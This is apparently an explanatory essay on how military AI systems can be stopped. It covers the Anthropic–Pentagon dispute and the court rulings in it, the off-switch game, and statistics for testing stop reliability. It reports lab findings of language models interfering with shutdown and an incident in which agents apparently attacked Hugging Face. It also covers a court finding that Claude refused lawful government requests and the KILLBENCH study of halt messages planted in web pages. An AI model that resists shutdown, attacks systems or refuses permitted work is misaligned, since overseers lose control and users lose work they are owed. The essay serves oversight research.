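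On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon's written case blurred the difference between demanding a veto and having one.

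Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat operations. He also wrote that it had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. That arrangement would work badly in a battle, especially if nobody answered. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, so it would bind only a commander who chose to respect the contract.

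Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered the rest of the memo in a sworn declaration. He said that once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type. The deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. In an April court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic*, the company said it had no "kill switch" of any kind for deployed models.

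This comes from an employee with an interest in the result. But the Pentagon had every reason to point to a back door if it knew of one, and it offered no evidence of any. On 17 March Michael warned the California court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger of updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It did not drop the claim everywhere, though, and in May Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still described the Pentagon as claiming that the company might shut off Claude at any time.

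The fear of a sabotaged update is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon tests each new model, but tests find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a fault appeared at random in one prompt out of 10,000, a test of 10,000 prompts would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by tying it to a phrase that no tester would think of. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update, so the risk is not unique to Anthropic. The Pentagon can keep running the old model until it trusts the new one.

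### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

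On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 (No. 26-1049). According to National Law Review, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks; the company's motive did not matter under this law.

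The majority therefore did not need to find a remote kill switch. Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

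*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes one example, a refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. It shows that refusals can disrupt government work, but it is weak evidence of how often the military version would refuse an order in combat.

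Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, in keeping with the words around it in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

The lawyers writing in National Law Review think the ruling could also apply to a company that can cut off access when a customer doesn't pay, or to one that can push out updates. The court did not decide this. If they are right, a supplier's kill switch could itself be a reason to exclude the supplier, even if the company meant to use it only in an emergency.

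On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that seventeen former national security officials filed a brief in support and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

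### Why a refusal is not a shutdown

Katsas's phrase about models "shutting down" conflates refusals with remote shutdowns, which an operator would experience very differently. When a model refuses, it declines one request and the rest of the system keeps running. The model may answer the next request, or even the same one reworded. A remote shutdown ends every task at once, including those that were going well.

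Refusal is also a poor safeguard against a model's own errors, because the model has to recognise that something is wrong. If Claude mistakes a school for a barracks, it has no reason to refuse to list the building as a target. A monitor that shares a weapon's camera is prone to the same common-cause failure, but here the monitor and the system it monitors are the same program.

The Pentagon has a fair complaint about refusals. Anthropic cannot alter the model once it is deployed, which prevents the company from sabotaging it but also from quickly fixing a refusal. An officer whose software refuses a lawful request in the middle of an operation can reword the request or try another model, but a permanent fix may have to wait for a new version.

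| Means of control | Who controls it | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Supplier and armed force, through the courts | Nothing by itself | Depends on the user keeping to it |
| Refusal trained into the model | Nobody, once the model is in use | One request | Misses errors the model does not recognise, and may block lawful orders |
| Supplier's remote shutdown | Supplier (Anthropic denies having one) | Every task | Supplier may not see what is going wrong |
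| Replacement model | Supplier trains it, armed force approves it | Known faults in the old model | Slow, and may bring new faults |
| Shutdown by the armed force | Whoever runs the servers | One task or all of them | Other work may depend on the model |

### Who should hold the switch

On a classified network, a supplier is even less able than usual to tell when to use a kill switch. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring software cannot intervene. The company would need to see classified prompts to use a remote shutdown sensibly, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to allow that. An enemy who broke into the company could also use the switch, much as Strategic Air Command feared the Soviets would use destruct codes.

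The D.C. Circuit's majority reached a similar conclusion on constitutional grounds. According to Stanciuc, it held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The ruling settles who has the authority, but an armed force has its own reasons to leave a system running after it has gone wrong. The force may be in battle, and the officer who could order the shutdown may have pushed for the software.

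A supplier may also learn of a flaw first, because it sees the same model fail for other customers. It does not need a switch to pass on a warning, but it does need to act quickly. The Banks and Gillibrand bill allows seven days, which would be a long time if the software were choosing targets.

Even if the armed force decides when to switch off a model, it still has to establish who can physically stop it. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) notes that Claude reached classified networks through Anthropic's work with the software company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services. A company that runs the servers can presumably stop the model even if the company that trained it cannot. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier will shut off a model applies at least as well to a cloud provider, and the Pentagon needs to know who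 at that provider would carry out a stop order at any hour.

A military network that runs an AI model probably needs switches at two levels. An analyst who sees Claude proposing absurd targets should be able to suspend that task without asking anyone. Stopping the model for every unit could endanger those relying on it under fire, so it makes sense to reserve that decision for a named officer, with one on duty at all times.

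### Removing software that other work depends on

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Several civilian agencies moved far faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the week. Agencies can cut off access quickly, but replacing the work Claude does takes longer, especially where it is part of a targeting system such as Maven.

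Hegseth said the six months would allow "a seamless transition". During that time, however, his department would be relying on a company it described as a possible saboteur. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Three days before he announced the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. That threat suggests the department could not easily do without Claude.

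Part of the difficulty is finding the software. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude, but a clean break still requires finding every copy. National Law Review asks whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting tool that runs on Claude, or another company's program with Claude embedded in it. Trade associations told the California court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. An officer who had to stop a faulty model in an emergency would need a list, prepared in advance, of everything that used it.

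It is unclear how much of Claude the Pentagon had removed by 1 September. A 26 March order by Judge Lin suspended the restrictions under her review, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a separate designation.

The 180 days were a planning deadline, not a measurement of how fast the Pentagon could act. If Claude had begun to send out false targets, commanders could have cut it off that day and lived with the disruption. But the expected disruption affects whether they would do so. Suppose p is the chance that the model is errant, H is the harm it will do if it keeps running, and C is the cost of losing it until a replacement is ready. A commander who weighs only these should stop the model when:

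p × H > C

If H is 100 and C is 5, a 5 per cent suspicion justifies a stop. If so much work depends on the model that C is 60, the commander should wait until the suspicion reaches 60 per cent. Dependence on the model therefore weakens the "decide" step of the stop chain even when the switch works.

Having a substitute ready to run lowers C. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, so a swap is possible for at least some civilian work. Replacing the model in a targeting system is harder, because its users would have to learn the new model's mistakes as well as its commands.

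### The off-switch game

Shutdown by the armed force assumes that the software will not interfere. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a mathematical paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined when a machine would have reason to interfere. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what a human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

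Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth 0. The robot does not know which case it is in, but a perfect overseer does and blocks only the bad one:

value of acting = (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4

value of deferring = (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. This remains true for an imperfect overseer, up to a point. If the overseer makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, whichever case it is, then:

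value of deferring = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 as long as e is below one third. If the overseer is wrong more often than that, the robot would do better to act without asking.

If the two kinds of error have separate rates, f for false stops and m for missed stops, deferring is worth 8 − 8f − 4m. An overseer who approves everything makes no false stops but misses every bad action, so f is 0, m is 1, and deferring is worth 4, the same as acting without permission. Critics of AI targeting describe this kind of rubber-stamping, and in the game it gives the robot no reason to wait.

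The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must share the human's goals, and its uncertainty about them must be realistic. The human must know something the robot doesn't. Waiting must not make the outcome worse, which is false under missile attack. If the risk of the missile arriving first lowered the expected value of waiting by more than 4 in the example, the robot would do better to act than to defer, even to a perfect overseer.

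The main objection is that the robot may be less uncertain than it should be. Suppose a flaw makes it believe that the action is good with probability 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8. It will value acting at 9.7, and will defer only to an overseer who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programmers' errors in a robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The objection is strong because the game gives a robot the least incentive to defer when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

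Developers also do not build today's language models to make this calculation. They train them to predict text and then to give answers that people or other programs rate highly, so nobody can directly look up how uncertain such a model is about its users' goals. The game is more useful as advice to designers than as a forecast of what Claude would do.

### Whether software would resist

A program that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid interruptions even if it has no concept of a switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that earns more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The lost reward may teach it to stay indoors, even in good weather. Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if it eventually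 learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. One common method, Q-learning, already has this property under certain conditions, because it learns from the best action available next and not from the action the robot was made to take. Another, Sarsa, needs a small change. Safe interruptibility concerns only what a program learns from interruptions, and doesn't ensure that the program will obey one. It also matters mainly during training, since a fixed model like Claude Gov learns nothing from a shutdown on a military network.

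In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These results are very weak evidence about a drone whose software only labels objects in images and steers towards one of them. Such software doesn't make plans that a shutdown would disrupt, and a separate circuit can cut its power in any case.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a hypothetical unit that has orders to "defend at all costs" and ignores a recall. Simple software could do this if an engineer had ranked its commands badly, an ordinary fault that testers could look for by sending the recall in every mode. The laboratory results are much more relevant to language-model agents that can run commands on the network that holds their own controls. Engineers should keep those controls on a separate system that the agents have no permission to change.

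### Stopping an agent from outside

An armed force may also want to stop an agent running on servers that the force does not control. Lee and colleagues planted halting messages in web pages to stop such agents. In their benchmark, KILLBENCH, they gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and scanning websites for security holes, and 250 legitimate tasks for comparison.

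The team tried four halting methods on five models, including Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2. Some agents worked from text and others from images. Some had instructions to ignore any halt message, and one model had its safety training removed. The message always appeared on the second web page the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused the task would read it. In practice, an agent might never visit a page containing the message, so the measured halt rates are an upper limit.

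The scoring separates agents that stop because of the message from those that would have refused anyway:

halt rate = immediate halts ÷ (all trials − refusals before the message)

If 40 of 100 agents refused at the start and 30 more halted as soon as they read the message, the halt rate would be 30 of the remaining 60, or 50 per cent. Agents that halted later, after doing part of the harmful task, count separately. This distinction is also useful for military systems, because stopping an attack halfway through may do little good.

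The messages disrupted legitimate agents and did not reliably halt the agents they were meant to stop. The chance that an agent would halt varied greatly from one model to another. The tests covered web tasks, not military ones, but they are good evidence against relying on a message that works only if the software follows it.

A force that runs its own models has better options for stopping them. It can end the program or revoke the model's passwords and network access, and neither step requires the model's cooperation. But the force must reach every part of the system, including any agents to which the model has delegated work.

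To stop an AI agent, an operator also has to know that the agent is its own. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but by then the attack had been over for a week, so shutting them down could not have prevented any of it. On a military network with agents from several suppliers, investigators could trace an attack much faster if every action carried a record of the agent that took it and the unit responsible for that agent.

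## What tests would show that a stop works

A stop that works in a demonstration could still fail one time in four. To find out how often it fails, testers have to use it many times in conditions like those of a real emergency.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a stop has the same chance, R, of working in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it works n times in a row is R^n. A poor stop can pass several trials by luck. One that works only 80 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of passing five in a row.

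Testers therefore need a run so long that a poor stop would be unlikely to get through it. If they want confidence C that the stop is at least as reliable as R, a stop with exactly that reliability should have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing every trial:

R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

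To show with 95 per cent confidence that a stop works at least 99 per cent of the time, testers need 299 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). A plan that allows one failure takes many more trials. Testers must choose the plan before they start, because adding trials until the results look good would give an unreliable stop extra chances to pass.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
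|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a good stop can fail the test. One that works 999 times in 1,000 has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A developer who has to show 0.99 reliability therefore needs a stop that is much more reliable than that, or the money for a longer test.

The X-62A fighter made far too few AI test flights to support such claims. If pilots had used an override successfully on all 21 flights, the result would have supported a reliability of only about 0.87. The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, and a flight on which nobody uses the override provides no evidence about whether it works. The F-16's ground-collision system has a much better test record, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If all of them succeeded, in conditions like those of ordinary service, they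 would support a reliability of about 0.998.

### Why a destruct system can claim 0.999

Under the range standard RCC 319, developers can claim a reliability of 0.999 for a rocket's destruct system by calculating it from the reliability of the parts, without firing the system 2,995 times. Suppose testers try one type of receiver 99 times without a failure, which supports a reliability of 0.97. If the rocket carries two of these receivers and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is no more than 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009, so the pair meets the standard.

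The engineers can use 99 trials instead of nearly 3,000 only because they assume that the receivers fail independently, which the trials did not test. If a bad batch of batteries disabled both receivers on one flight in 500, the pair's reliability would fall to about 0.997. The separate batteries and spacing that RCC 319 calls for help to justify the assumption, and its harsh vibration tests make each trial stronger evidence of reliability.

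Backup copies and stress tests are much weaker evidence of reliability for learned software than for hardware. Two copies of a neural network will make the same mistake on the same image, so the second copy adds no protection against it. There is also no good equivalent of shaking a hardware part harder than it will be shaken in use, because a network that copes with thick fog may fail in thin fog with an unusual shadow.

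The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, warns that there may be no physical model that can predict a machine-learning component's outputs, so testers have to test the whole system. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

The practical solution is to keep learned software out of the stop path. If the stop command goes through a simple receiver to a relay that cuts the power, engineers can test those parts as they would test rocket parts. They may also be able to prove mathematically that a small timer program always meets its specification, which is usually too expensive for a large system. Neither method tests the operator, so trials with people are still necessary.

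### Testing each step of the stop chain

Testers don't have to run the whole chain in every trial. If they try each of its six steps 299 times without a failure, the results support a reliability of 0.99 for the whole chain, provided that each step works as well in the chain as it does alone. They could test operators in a simulator and radios on a range. But an operator who notices a fault late has less time to decide what to do, so some trials must run the whole chain, from the start of the fault to the safe state.

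To find out whether operators notice errors, testers should plant faults without warning the operators. An operator who knows that a fault is coming will watch for it, which makes the test much easier than the job. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Realistic trials are slow because real faults are rare. If testers plant one fault in every ten shifts, 299 faults will take 2,990 shifts, or about 30 shifts each for 100 operators. Planting faults more often saves time but keeps operators more alert than they would be in service, so the results will look too good.

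For systems that a person only supervises, the guidebook recommends testing whether the system can detect an anomaly and alert the operator, and whether the operator responds well. These tests would miss some of the most dangerous faults, which trigger no alert. Before the second Patriot shootdown, the system reported a false track as a ballistic missile and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Testers should therefore include some faults that trigger no alert. The test controls described in the guidebook would make this practical, because they let testers change sensor readings and insert software faults.

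Testers must measure how long operators take to notice a fault and decide to stop the system, counting from when the fault begins, not when the alarm sounds. An average can hide late stops. If nine operators take 5 seconds each and the tenth takes 25, the average is 7 seconds, which is within a 9-second limit even though one stop in ten came too late. The useful figure is the share of stops made in time, in tests that include operators who are tired or doing other work.

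Testers should jam the radio link from various distances and at different points in the mission. Open-air jamming can disrupt nearby aircraft and phones, so they may have to run some of these tests in a shielded room. They should record how often the stop command gets through and what the vehicle does when it doesn't.

A second group of testers should try to forge the command, as an enemy would. They could send commands with the wrong key, replay old ones, or delay a genuine one until it has expired. The vehicle should ignore all of these and still obey the next genuine command. The zero-failure rule does not help much here because it assumes that failures occur at random, and a clever forgery may still work after 299 clumsy ones have failed. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the Pentagon has issued a new manual for cyber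 testing during development, covering all its systems.

Testers should also try the stop with some hardware broken. They can disconnect a battery, cut a cable to one receiver or freeze the main computer, then send the stop command. A stop system with 20 parts has 20 single failures and 190 pairs of failures to test. The guidebook calls this failure path testing and includes lost networks and computers that run out of memory. Testers should also send the command in every operating mode, since a vehicle that stops on patrol may not stop during an attack.

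Trials with many vehicles are easy to overcount. Suppose testers send 15 stop commands to a swarm of 20 drones, and every drone stops each time. One fault in the shared command could have affected the whole swarm, so the test includes only 15 trials of that command, which support a reliability of about 0.82. Counting each drone's stop as a separate trial would give 300 successes and overstate the supported reliability as 0.99.

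Finally, testers have to confirm the safe state with equipment that is not part of the vehicle. Starship's destruct system would have passed a test that ended when the detonators fired, even though the vehicle broke up late. After a vehicle stops, testers should also keep watching it and restore its link to check that it doesn't restart by itself.

### Counting false stops

A monitor that stopped every run would pass a test in which every run had a planted fault. Testers therefore have to include normal runs, in which the right decision is to let the system continue, and count how often the operator or the monitor stops one.

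Showing that false stops are rare may take more runs than testing with planted faults. When real errors are rare, a monitor may need a false-stop rate of no more than 0.1 per cent. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 2,995 normal runs without a false stop. Units can easily record normal runs during ordinary training.

Testers must measure missed stops and false stops at the same sensitivity setting. Otherwise a manufacturer could report missed stops from the monitor's most sensitive setting and false stops from its least sensitive. Both figures would be true, but the monitor would not achieve them together at any one setting.

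### Why trials must resemble use

If testers run 299 trials on clear days without jamming, they have evidence only about those conditions. Suppose the stop works 99 per cent of the time in those conditions but 40 per cent of the time under jamming, and the enemy jams the link in a fifth of real missions. The stop will then work in about 87 per cent of missions. Testers should report the results with and without jamming separately, because a commander facing a jammer needs to know the 40 per cent figure.

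Learned software makes this problem worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, they may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Such failures are hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how the model reaches its decisions. The same problem can affect a stop when learned software helps to spot errors, as it would in some supervisory layers.

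Choosing test conditions carefully can reduce the number of trials. If five conditions, such as weather and range, each have four settings, there are 1,024 combinations. Testers can include every pair of settings at least once in only 16 well-chosen runs. This is a good way to find combinations that make the stop fail, but one run per pair is too few to measure how often it fails under a given combination.

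The operators in these tests should come from ordinary units, not from the company that built the system, and the testers need to agree with them on what counts as success. CNAS (2025) recommended that developers, testers and operators keep revising their measures together, because good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations. A radio that delivers every stop command within half a second would score very well, but that helps little if the operator's screen doesn't show which drone to stop.

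Simulation can cover tests that are too numerous or too dangerous to fly. A computer can simulate a stop thousands of times overnight, with a different wind, fault or position in each run. It can also search for conditions where a small change makes a stop fail, and testers can then try those cases with real vehicles.

A run of 2,995 successful simulated stops supports a reliability of 0.999 only for the simulated vehicle. A simulation that assumed perfect communication between a drone boat's onboard systems and its autonomy software would have missed the weakness reported after the 2025 accidents off California. The X-62A's first AI flights also differed somewhat from the simulations. A good compromise is to connect the real receiver, computer and stop circuit to a simulated mission, as launch ranges do with rocket destruct systems, and then check a sample of the results in live trials.

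### Testing again after each update

A software update can break a stop that used to work, for instance by making the computer too busy to read the command. Engineers look for this with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. The guidebook advises including tests of how the system handles failures, so that engineers repeat them after each change.

If a new software version came out every month, repeating all 299 live trials for each would mean 3,588 trials a year, which would be very expensive. A separate stop circuit reduces the work, because earlier trials of its receiver and relay remain valid if the update hasn't changed those parts. Engineers then need only a few live trials to check that the new software hasn't interfered with the circuit.

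Operators have to be tested again when the AI is updated. A new version may make different mistakes, which operators haven't learned to recognise. A better version can also make them less watchful, because they see fewer errors. Systems that keep learning in the field are even harder to test, because each test result applies only to the software as it was that day. For a weapon, freezing the software between tests would be safer.

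### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 has called for realistic testing of autonomous weapons since 2012, as Firlej and Taeihagh note. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, gives more detailed rules for operational tests, the trials that show whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual is part of a new policy of one instruction and five manuals, according to the annual report for 2024 from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

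The manual covers much of what testing a stop would require. Testers must evaluate how quickly the system responds to its users, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. They must also consider the Pentagon's "governable" principle. Some test data must stay hidden from the developers, which makes it harder to tune the software to the test. Testers are supposed to use simulation to explore failures that would be unsafe to try live.

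The manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Test plans must include the regression tests needed when a model is retrained. Testers are to support automatic alert and disengage systems, as well as ways to go back to an earlier software version if a new one performs badly. Going back is a useful alternative to switching the AI off, provided someone has tested the change between versions.

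The manual doesn't set a minimum success rate for a stop, the number of faults to plant or a maximum time for an operator to react. A test team could watch three operators each stop a drone once and report that users can react to unexpected behaviour, even though three successes support a reliability of only about 0.37.

It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. Its detailed rules therefore don't cover large language models such as Claude, even when the military uses them on classified networks. This is understandable because a premature rule could require the wrong tests. But the Pentagon already uses these models without mature test methods, and testers could measure how long it takes to revoke a model's access without understanding how the model works.

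The 2025 guidebook, which covers testing during development, has gaps too. It leaves out software that advises people but does not act physically, which seems to exclude targeting software. It also acknowledges that there are no clear and established standards for testing "governable" and the other AI principles the Pentagon adopted more than five years earlier.

One of the guidebook's examples shows why a standard would help. Commanders urgently want an autonomous system for a coming operation. It could save lives, but it has shown unintended behaviour several times, and nobody has tested it in some of the conditions it will face. The guidebook leaves open whether they can ethically use it. Commanders could judge this much better if they knew whether operators had stopped the system in all 299 of 299 unannounced faults or in only 20 of 30.

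### Who does the testing

The armed services' own test teams run most of the tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, sets policy, oversees the testing of major programmes and publishes an annual report on them, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office is valuable because it is independent of the people who want to field the weapon.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, and put Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, in charge. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He may have been right about some of it, since two offices checking the same test plan can waste months. But the cut came just as the office had new rules for AI to enforce, and testing a stop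 properly takes more people than before, because somebody has to design hidden faults and check that nobody has warned the operators.

A year later Hegseth gave one official much of the responsibility for drones. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), puts this manager in charge of buying most smaller drones, drone boats and ground robots, along with the software that controls swarms. The manager also sets their safety certification standards, oversees their operational tests and decides when they are ready for mass production.

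Under this arrangement, a single manager could require the same stop tests for every drone. Otherwise, separate programmes would probably invent their own tests, and commanders could not compare the results. The memorandum also gives the manager the power, within the law, to halt the fielding of any system.

The same official also has to deliver drones quickly, in a department whose memorandum calls speed "paramount". A failed stop test would delay the manager's own programme. Rocket ranges avoid this conflict of interest by having range staff, not the launch company, operate the destruct console. The drone manager must report test outcomes to the deputy secretary every quarter, which provides some oversight, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

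The manager's authority also has exceptions. Major programmes already under way, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, stay with their existing managers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. These uncrewed jets are among the systems that most need a reliable stop, because they will fly alongside human pilots.

Project Agincourt, launched in September 2026, divided the work again. According to National Law Review, the manager's office is the organisation to watch for testing during development, and a task force for autonomous warfare is the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would also give a new robotics command its own authority to run operational tests. Troops who will work beside a drone may be demanding testers because they have a strong interest in being able to stop it, but their commanders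 may be less demanding if they would otherwise have to go into battle without it. DOT&E could counter that pressure by choosing some of the planted faults and keeping them secret from the task force.

### Whether anyone has published a stop rate

It is unclear whether any public report gives a measured rate of successful stops for a fielded autonomous weapon. The published record of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system may come closest, but that system protects a human pilot, and the record leaves out the times it failed or took control unnecessarily in service.

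The armed forces may have measured stop rates and kept them secret. They have good reason to hide some details, because an enemy who knew that a certain jammer blocked six stop commands in ten would know which jammer to build. That reason is weaker for results obtained without jamming, and it doesn't justify withholding the jamming results from Congress. The Pentagon could publish the number of planted faults, the share that operators stopped in time and the number of false stops, and give the jamming results to the defence committees in a classified annex.
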